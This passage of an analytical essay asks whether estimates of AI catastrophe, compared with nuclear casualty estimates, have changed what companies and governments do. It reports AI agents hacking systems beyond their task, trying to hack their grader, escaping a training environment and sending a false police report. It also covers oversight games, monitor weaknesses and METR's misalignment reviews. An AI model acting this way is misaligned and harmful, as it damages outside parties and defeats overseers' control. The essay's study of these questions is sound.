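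The infographics also showed deaths from the explosions, so we cannot tell from the poll how much of the change came from the information about nuclear winter. Ingram measured opinions formed within minutes, and nobody knows how long they lasted. Still, the result fits the story that Castro changed his mind after his Soviet briefing.

Vivid descriptions may affect people more than death totals do. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*, from the campaign group World BEYOND War, summarises two survey experiments in which vivid information about an attack's effects made people less likely to support it. Reagan also left a fuller record of his distress at a television film than at his first briefing on the war plan.

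Inside a government, however, officials usually hear a warning along with an argument from the other side. Sagan and Valentino (2025) have since come closer to those conditions in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* by testing hawkish and dovish messages against each other.

### Probabilities instead of death tolls

Warnings about AI often give the probability of a catastrophe instead of a death toll. The refugee study also tested how people respond to probabilities. In half of the versions, the purification equipment had a 60 percent chance of working, which cut the expected number of lives saved from 1,500 a day to 900. The students' average rating fell only from 5.67 to 5.33, and they chose to send the plane 74 percent of the time instead of 78 percent.

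If people treated warnings about AI the same way, an expert who raised the stated chance of extinction from 6 to 10 percent would change few minds. A questionnaire about water is weak evidence for this, and people may treat a small chance of disaster quite differently from a large chance of success. Ingram's poll is a closer parallel in one respect, because an AI catastrophe could also kill the person reading the warning. But his respondents had no part in carrying out the policy they were judging, while an engineer at an AI company who reads such a warning is also under pressure from a manager and a release date.

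### Why a planner's feelings may matter less

These experiments recorded the opinions and hypothetical choices of students and members of the public. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, by one of the researchers behind the 2024 survey, argues that presidents, advisers and military leaders have the same biases as other people because they have the same kind of brain. It is plausible that large numbers feel the same to them, but this does not show that the feeling affects their work.

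Suppose two planners in Omaha must each give a target at least a 90 percent chance of being hit. One is horrified by the death toll and the other feels nothing. If each weapon has a 57 percent chance of arriving, the average in SIOP-62, two weapons give about an 82 percent chance of a hit and three give about 92 percent, so both planners assign three. If the fallout would then exceed the permitted dose in Finland, both raise the height of the bursts. Ellsberg thought the real planners were decent people, and decent people could have made these choices.

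A vague duty leaves more room for bias than a numerical limit. Quist explains in *The Problem with Proportionality in War* that the law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage. The law gives no number, so an officer has to judge what is excessive. Quist cites a warning by Slovic and the legal scholar Amichai Cohen that gut instinct can cut this judgement short. The fallout constraint was a number, so planners could see when they had exceeded it, regardless of how they felt.

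Incentives can lead officials to raise or avoid the subject of casualties. The Navy officers who complained about the projected death toll of SIOP-62 may have been sincerely troubled, but their rivalry with the Air Force gave them a reason to speak up that Air Force officers lacked.

How a task is framed determines whether people have to think about the deaths at all. The officer who told a questioner that his subject was counter-military operations could leave out 100 million deaths without being numb to them, because his job was to report on something else. Framing also made a large difference among the students. In a third study, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million, and 65 percent demanded more lives if the disease killed more people. When the same students saw three treatments side by side with the number of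 lives each would save, only about 16 percent ranked them by the proportion saved.

Individual bias probably matters most in a leader who can act alone. McDermott (2026) argues in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that authoritarian leaders are freer to let their biases affect their decisions, because institutions and public opinion constrain them less. An American president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons in a crisis also resembles the survey respondents more than a planner does, because he alone chooses from a short list of options, each perhaps with a death toll.

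Other people write the list of options a president chooses from. Slovic and colleagues recommend that the list always include a real non-nuclear option, and that the procedure require time for deliberation and someone to argue the other side. These rules could help even a president who felt much the same about 100,000 deaths as about 2 million.

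## Whether estimates of AI catastrophe have changed what AI companies do

A catastrophe probability is a person's or group's stated chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Warnings about AI usually include such a probability but no estimate of deaths. A nuclear casualty estimate was the number of people who would die if someone carried out a particular plan, regardless of how likely anyone was to order it.

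A 5 percent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people is an expected toll of 400 million, not far below the 600 million in Ellsberg's account. But a nuclear planner in Omaha could lower his estimated toll by raising the height of a burst or dropping a city from the target list. An AI engineer given the 5 percent estimate has no comparable options, because nobody intends the catastrophe and nobody knows which decision would reduce the chance to 4 percent.

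Estimates of AI catastrophe also rest on much thinner evidence than nuclear casualty estimates did. Nuclear analysts started with death rates from Hiroshima and argued about wind, shelter and fire. The Pentagon's 1975 casualty estimates for an attack on missile silos and bases differed by a factor of about five. No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers have no death rates to start from, and serious researchers put the probability of one anywhere from well under 1 percent to more than 90 percent.

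### Surveys and stated probabilities

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the largest up to that time. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was about 16 percent because a minority gave very high answers.

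Grace and colleagues asked another group for the chance that such an outcome would result from humans' inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way the outcome could happen, so the chance should be lower, but the median answer was 10 percent. The survey is good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously but poor evidence for any particular number, so a company would be unwise to base a decision on the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

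Leaders of AI companies have given higher figures. In a 2023 podcast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and in 2025 he said 25 percent. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has said 10 to 20 percent. Both men gave these figures in interviews, and neither published a calculation or named a level of risk at which he would stop developing AI.

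### After the 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

Within a year all three companies had published safety frameworks, which are rules that link a model's measured capabilities or risks to required safeguards or limits on release. The statement may have helped, but the British government was also pressing companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. None of the three stopped building more capable models. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but it dissolved the team in May 2024. Musk signed an open letter in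 March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and founded xAI that year.

So new rules and further AI development followed the warnings. In 2023, Altman, his colleague Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave reasons for continuing development. They wrote that the benefits were tremendous, that the cost of building was falling every year, and that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail.

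Amodei did not want to slow down in 2023 either. Looking back in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about timing, and it shows that a person can believe there is a substantial chance of disaster and still see no use in waiting.

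### Tegmark's call for a calculation

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought AI companies should have to do more than comment on the risk in interviews. In May 2025 he called on them to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI. He hoped that agreement on a figure would create the political will for international safety rules.

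The name comes from Arthur Compton, a physicist who led part of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 some of its scientists worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million, but that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The Guardian's report on Tegmark's proposal gives the odds as one in three million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, later said there had never been any such probability, because the calculations had shown that ignition was impossible.

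The precedent is therefore weaker as historical evidence than it first appears. It is more useful as an example of a rule, because in Buck's account Compton set the level of risk at which he would stop before he knew the estimate. The fallout constraint on American war plans was also a limit set in advance, and it was one of the few numbers that led planners to change anything.

Tegmark's own attempt draws on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which a weaker model had to supervise a stronger one. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player *d* points behind has a 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) chance of winning, or about 9 percent for a 400-point gap.

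They then calculated whether a chain of supervisors, each watching a model only somewhat stronger than itself, could do better. Across a total gap of 400 points, the best chain succeeded 52 percent of the time in a debating game but only 9 to 14 percent in the other three games, one of which involved finding sabotaged code. Tegmark estimated a more than 90 percent chance that a race to build superintelligence would end in loss of control.

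That conclusion is based mostly on judgement, not on the games themselves. It assumes that the games resemble real supervision, that the real gap would be at least as large, and that one failure would be enough to lose control for good. The calculation is still easier to test than a number given on a podcast, because a critic can change one assumption and see how the result changes. Outside physicists did this with the Pentagon's casualty estimates in the 1970s.

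No AI company appears to have published a Compton constant. The closest thing to a response is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), though it doesn't mention Tegmark's proposal. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, so the question is how to build it as well as whether to.

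The risk of AI catastrophe isn't fixed, but that is a poor reason for not estimating it. Nuclear death tolls also depended on planners' choices, which is why estimating them was useful. An AI company could likewise estimate the chance of losing control of its systems under its present safeguards and under better ones. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to calculate these chances reliably.

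### Hacking tests and decisions about release

AI companies measure their models' capabilities much more readily than they estimate the chance of catastrophe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that quantifying risks guides the company's research priorities, and describes tests for capabilities that could enable harmful behaviour. Some capability measurements have affected model releases.

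In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its ability to hack computers. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software first. Outside tests support Anthropic's claim about the model's ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

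A more reserved review by the research group Epoch AI in June found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear gain in the ability to find them. That month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic did show restraint by restricting the model, and its stated reason was the model's measured ability. The restriction lasted about two months and delayed general access to this class of model without preventing it. The delay may have been enough if the selected organisations used it to fix their software. The limited release also brought Anthropic publicity and pleased important customers, so the model's ability may not have been the company's only reason.

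OpenAI had a written threshold for the same danger. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. While developing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that it could not rule out the Critical level.

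OpenAI later released the model. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that it was the company's first to reach the Critical level. It had scored perfectly on a public test of exploiting software flaws, and had found previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems by itself. OpenAI described it as better at staying within the boundaries of a task, but independent testers recorded it going beyond them.

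Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a security firm, compares it with OpenAI's previous leading model on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty of the challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol, success rate | GPT-6 Astra, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On 1 December 2026, when GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, were already on sale, AISI reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The test was easier because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. AISI still judged that the result supported the Critical rating.

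OpenAI has loosened its rule on when safeguards are good enough to release a model that has reached a threshold. The first version of its framework, from December 2023, required OpenAI to score a model's risk again after safeguards were in place. OpenAI could release the model only if this second score was "medium" or lower, and had to stop developing it if the score remained at Critical. The April 2025 version dropped the second score. Under that version, OpenAI decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, both during development and at release.

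The Joint Chiefs treated the fallout limits similarly when they approved SIOP-63 even though the plan still exceeded them. In both cases the number led people to add precautions but not to stop what they were making.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic comes closest to publishing an estimate of the risk of catastrophe from its own models. In its risk reports, it describes the risk in words, such as "very low", and explains why. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low but not negligible.

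The next review was harsher. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. The criticism had some effect on the text, and METR (2026) updated its review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

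In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's review of that section, published on 20 October, gave a best guess that "low" was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

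This agreement is more worrying than the rating suggests. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, each improvement raises the risk unless the safeguards get better too. Anthropic released its next leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, less than three weeks later. The review assessed the risk as of July, so it gave little reassurance about stronger models, though it also did not show that the new release was dangerous.

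METR now has better access than the panel that questioned the Pentagon for the Senate in 1975. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. The Cold War record suggests that such access matters, since presidents got the options they had asked for only when civilians could read the plans in detail. But those civilians had the defense secretary's authority behind them. METR's staff can report that a safeguard is inadequate, but Anthropic still decides whether to release the model.

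### What changed Amodei's mind

The clearest change of position by a company leader came in September 2026, when Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. He had already warned in January of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and his public estimate of the probability of catastrophe was three years old. He attributes the change to two recent developments.

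One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that more capable but equally misaligned agents could, within 6 to 12 months, take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

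So an estimate did play a part, but it was a forecast of a specific harm from a kind of failure that had just occurred. Amodei's earlier belief that catastrophe was possible may have prepared him to take the incident seriously when, he says, others were tempted to dismiss it, but that belief had not led him to slow down before.

Two months later, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The main purpose was to secure the model's weights, the files that would let a thief run it, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

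Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an accident of its own, in which an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, found the 14-day waiting period so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the companies to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Häggström first thought Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 50, but now thought 85 was closer. He thinks the driver should stop the car. He optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude before AI becomes overwhelmingly capable,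 in which case the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

That sum leaves out the six-week delay, and Amodei presents the waiting period as an experiment and a small first step. But Häggström is right that two weeks is very little time given a 25 percent chance of disaster.

### A limit on how well models predict text

On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further in principle, proposing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

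It does suggest a measure. A week earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had argued for using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own scores, although they help its competitors. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it typically gives the correct piece a 1 in 10 chance, its perplexity is 10, and if it improves to 1 in 8, its perplexity falls to 8. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which in this example would fall from 2.30 to 2.08.

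Perplexity is attractive because it gives one number for a general ability. A limit would bar every company from going below a set perplexity until people were good enough at understanding and monitoring what models do.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks.

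Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives some of his figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

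A company could also deliberately raise a model's loss without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a very capable model could surely work without the letter Z. It would predict ordinary English poorly wherever a Z appeared, which would raise its perplexity, but it could still write software.

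Jared Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting the first stage of training would push companies to do more of the second, reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

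Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among models whose weights anyone can download, general ability at a given perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as that of the best models, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov doubts can be assumed, a limit might still slow progress, but would at most halve its speed. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies would probably put more effort into whatever the limit didn't restrict.

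Halving the pace would be a much larger change than a wait of 14 days. Larsen and his co-authors think that even a simple version, in which companies train no model with lower perplexity for a few months, would be good, though not as good as other proposals. Pachocki had himself listed advances outside the first stage as a problem and had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two chief scientists mostly disagree about how much to rely on a single measure. Neither has proposed a value for the limit, so it doesn't yet restrain any company.

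### The case for carrying on

Amodei still considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He also writes that the benefits are great, and his essays mention curing most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Altman and Brockman likewise call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they argue for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

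Their argument about rivals explains why a high catastrophe probability may not change a company's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 30 percent if a careful company leaves the field and 25 percent if it stays. The company should stay, even though 25 percent is appalling. If its presence instead makes everyone race faster and raises the chance to 35 percent, it should leave. The decision depends on how much the company's presence changes the chance of disaster, which a single overall estimate doesn't show.

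Amodei believes Anthropic lowers the risk through a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the concession outweighs the benefit. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he grants that the effect on recruitment is real and that careless developers can make the risks much worse. But he argues that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing towards superintelligence itself, and that the safety standard it encourages them to adopt is woefully inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence others without being in the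 lead.

The argument about rivals may justify staying in the industry, but it gives much less reason to build the most capable model. Amodei replies that a leading company has more influence, which may well be true, but he doesn't estimate how much the extra influence improves safety or how much the extra speed shortens the time to prepare.

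## Whether estimates of AI catastrophe have changed what governments do

A government can make every AI company under its laws slow down at the same time, which no company can do. An estimate of the overall chance of disaster is little help to a single company deciding whether to leave the race. It is closer to what a government needs to know, because a government can decide whether the race goes ahead.

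Yet no government appears to have published its own estimate of AI catastrophe. Every year, a staff of officers estimated the results of a nuclear war for Eisenhower and Kennedy. Officials who ask about AI mostly get descriptions of what could go wrong and a warning that experts disagree about how likely it is.

### Official reports without a probability

The British government could put such an estimate in its National Risk Register, which scores dangers by likelihood and harm. The 2023 edition gave a pandemic a 5 to 25 percent chance of happening within five years and put it in the top band for harm, which starts at just over 1,000 deaths. It also listed AI, but as a "chronic" risk, a long-running problem that the government didn't score. That October the Government Office for Science wrote that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, and that many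 experts thought the chance very low. One reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, draws on experts nominated by some 30 countries. Its first edition, in January 2025, gave no probability for a loss of control. It reported that some experts considered one implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

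In December 2022, the US Congress passed a law ordering an assessment of global catastrophic risks. The law required separate estimates of each threat's likelihood and consequences, except where these were not feasible or credible. RAND wrote the assessment in 2024. As the exception allowed, it described the danger from AI in words rather than numbers and stressed how uncertain that danger was.

In 2025 RAND's Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon used a different method, testing the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered diseases, and deliberate heating of the planet with powerful greenhouse gases. They could not show that AI would definitely cause extinction in any of them, but they could not rule it out. Killing everyone would be extremely hard because people are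 numerous, widely scattered and adaptable.

They concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. They gave no probability. Their list may still be more useful to an official than a percentage, because a government can watch for these abilities and restrict who makes the gases.

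The nearest thing to an official probability of AI catastrophe came from a 2024 report that the State Department commissioned from a small firm, Gladstone AI. The report warned of a possible "extinction-level threat". The firm had asked some employees of leading AI companies for the chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. The report called these figures informal and probably biased. No such incident happened that year, which is weak evidence against the estimates, since even the highest left an 80 percent chance of no incident. The report also recommended making it illegal to train models above a certain amount of computing power, but Congress passed no such law.

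### What officials reacted to

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made companies tell the government about their largest training runs. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and that it gave him more to worry about. Officials had been working on the order for months, so the film probably strengthened a concern he already had, as *The Day After* did for Reagan. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

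Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a race to superintelligence that can end in human extinction. The scenario worried him but did not persuade him to slow AI development, and he asked what would happen if the United States paused and China didn't.

Events in 2026 had more visible effects. By mid-October, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which credits Axios. The EU's AI Office also sent the two companies questions about agents that had hacked outside organisations. In September, campaign groups pressing the Senate for binding standards cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers, and quoted no probability.

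The history of one bill shows how far opinion in Congress moved. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would still have set uniform national standards, and would have required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

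By December Trahan had revised the bill so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws, and two stronger proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but none is law.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
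|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Strictest rule | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe depends on a probability of catastrophe. The limits in the SAFE AI Act most resemble the fallout constraint in the American war plans, because it would be possible to measure whether a company had exceeded them. But in the text that Hashim and colleagues quote, the company would "specify" the limits it must keep to, so their effect would depend largely on whether the regulator could reject generous ones. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost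 immediately, and most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress had passed the draft the week it appeared, those later measures would have begun in June 2028.

Stated probabilities do not explain this change well. Researchers and company leaders had been giving alarming figures since at least 2023, and Congress had done little in response. The new factors in 2026 were the incidents and an election in which Democrats won back control of Congress. The older warnings may still have helped legislators see a hacked website as a sign of something worse, in which case the figures became useful only after an incident.

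### Company leaders' warnings in court

On 12 November four non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses the companies of assigning "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of everyone on the planet.

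The complaint cites Amodei's figure of 25 percent. He gave this as the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction, so it doesn't quite support the accusation. The complaint also quotes a 2015 remark by Altman that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

The legal case could survive without the 25 percent estimate. The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and name five practices they consider unlawful, including letting AI improve itself and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats. The leaders' warnings mainly help to show that the companies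 knew about the danger.

The complaint begins with incidents in which AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement by one of the plaintiffs, mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline.

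No court had ruled on the suit by mid-November. It may first make executives more careful in interviews, since plaintiffs can now cite an honest estimate in a complaint. But executives have less freedom to leave warnings out of documents for investors. Anthropic said in its share sale documents that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover.

Companies that hold back also face legal risk. Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, notes that a separate suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

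Florida may have had a quicker effect. In September it asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesperson later told Reuters that OpenAI had paused training after the filing and that the pause would last until the company had added safeguards. But the pause also followed the agent's escape, so OpenAI might have paused without Florida's filing. The judge had not yet ruled.

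### China's warning

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published 青 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay, which jacquesthibs (2026) discusses at length in *Trump on superintelligence*, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warns that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not expect, and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest yet in such an authoritative outlet.

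The only percentages in the essay are about inequality between countries. According to World Bank figures it cites, a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of AI venture capital.

*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), published on the journal's website in July after the break-in at Hugging Face, quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes human control completely. It also quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. The November essay's warning is graver and concerns human survival, but it includes no probability. That may be because different authors wrote the two pieces, or because a party journal was unwilling to endorse a foreign scientist's guess.

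The essay's remedies are much milder than its warning. 青 wants AI to remain under human control and governments to draw red lines, but proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. The essay also attacks export controls, and jacquesthibs notes that it never calls for slowing down. Some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion and not as a change of policy. The editors were at least comfortable with the warning, because 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract on the journal's website 11 days later, repeated it word for word.

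Chinese officials had begun preparing before either article appeared. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that extinction warnings by Anthropic researchers were drawing attention in China, where policymakers were already working on some of the same risks. That month China published the third version of its AI safety governance framework, which lists loss of control and malicious use as dangers.

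### Trump and Xi

On 24 September, before a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he expected no moves towards guardrails on superintelligence and wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The two leaders then agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the 19th Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". His closest remark to a risk estimate was that superintelligence "may be too super". China's record of the meeting is short and adds little.

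Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi and Biden had made a narrower promise in 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders can make such promises without estimating any risk, simply because they dislike the idea of a machine starting a war. The promises are also very hard for outsiders to check.

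Between Trump's two statements, more incidents became public and his party lost Congress. Either of these, or meeting Xi, might have softened his position, but there is no sign that an estimate of the probability of catastrophe did.

### The argument over an official number

Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, compares the risk from AI with the risks other industries accept. In an interview with a Chinese news site, 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, he cites a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure he takes from leading AI researchers. He says aviation, medicine and nuclear power accept risks far below 1 percent, sometimes as low as 0.001 percent.

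Taken literally, these figures make AI's risk 20,000 times as large as the lowest industrial risk. But Miailhe doesn't say whether the industrial figures are per flight, per patient or per year, and the 20 percent is for the whole future. The gap would probably remain enormous in any units, but an official would need to settle on units before writing a rule.

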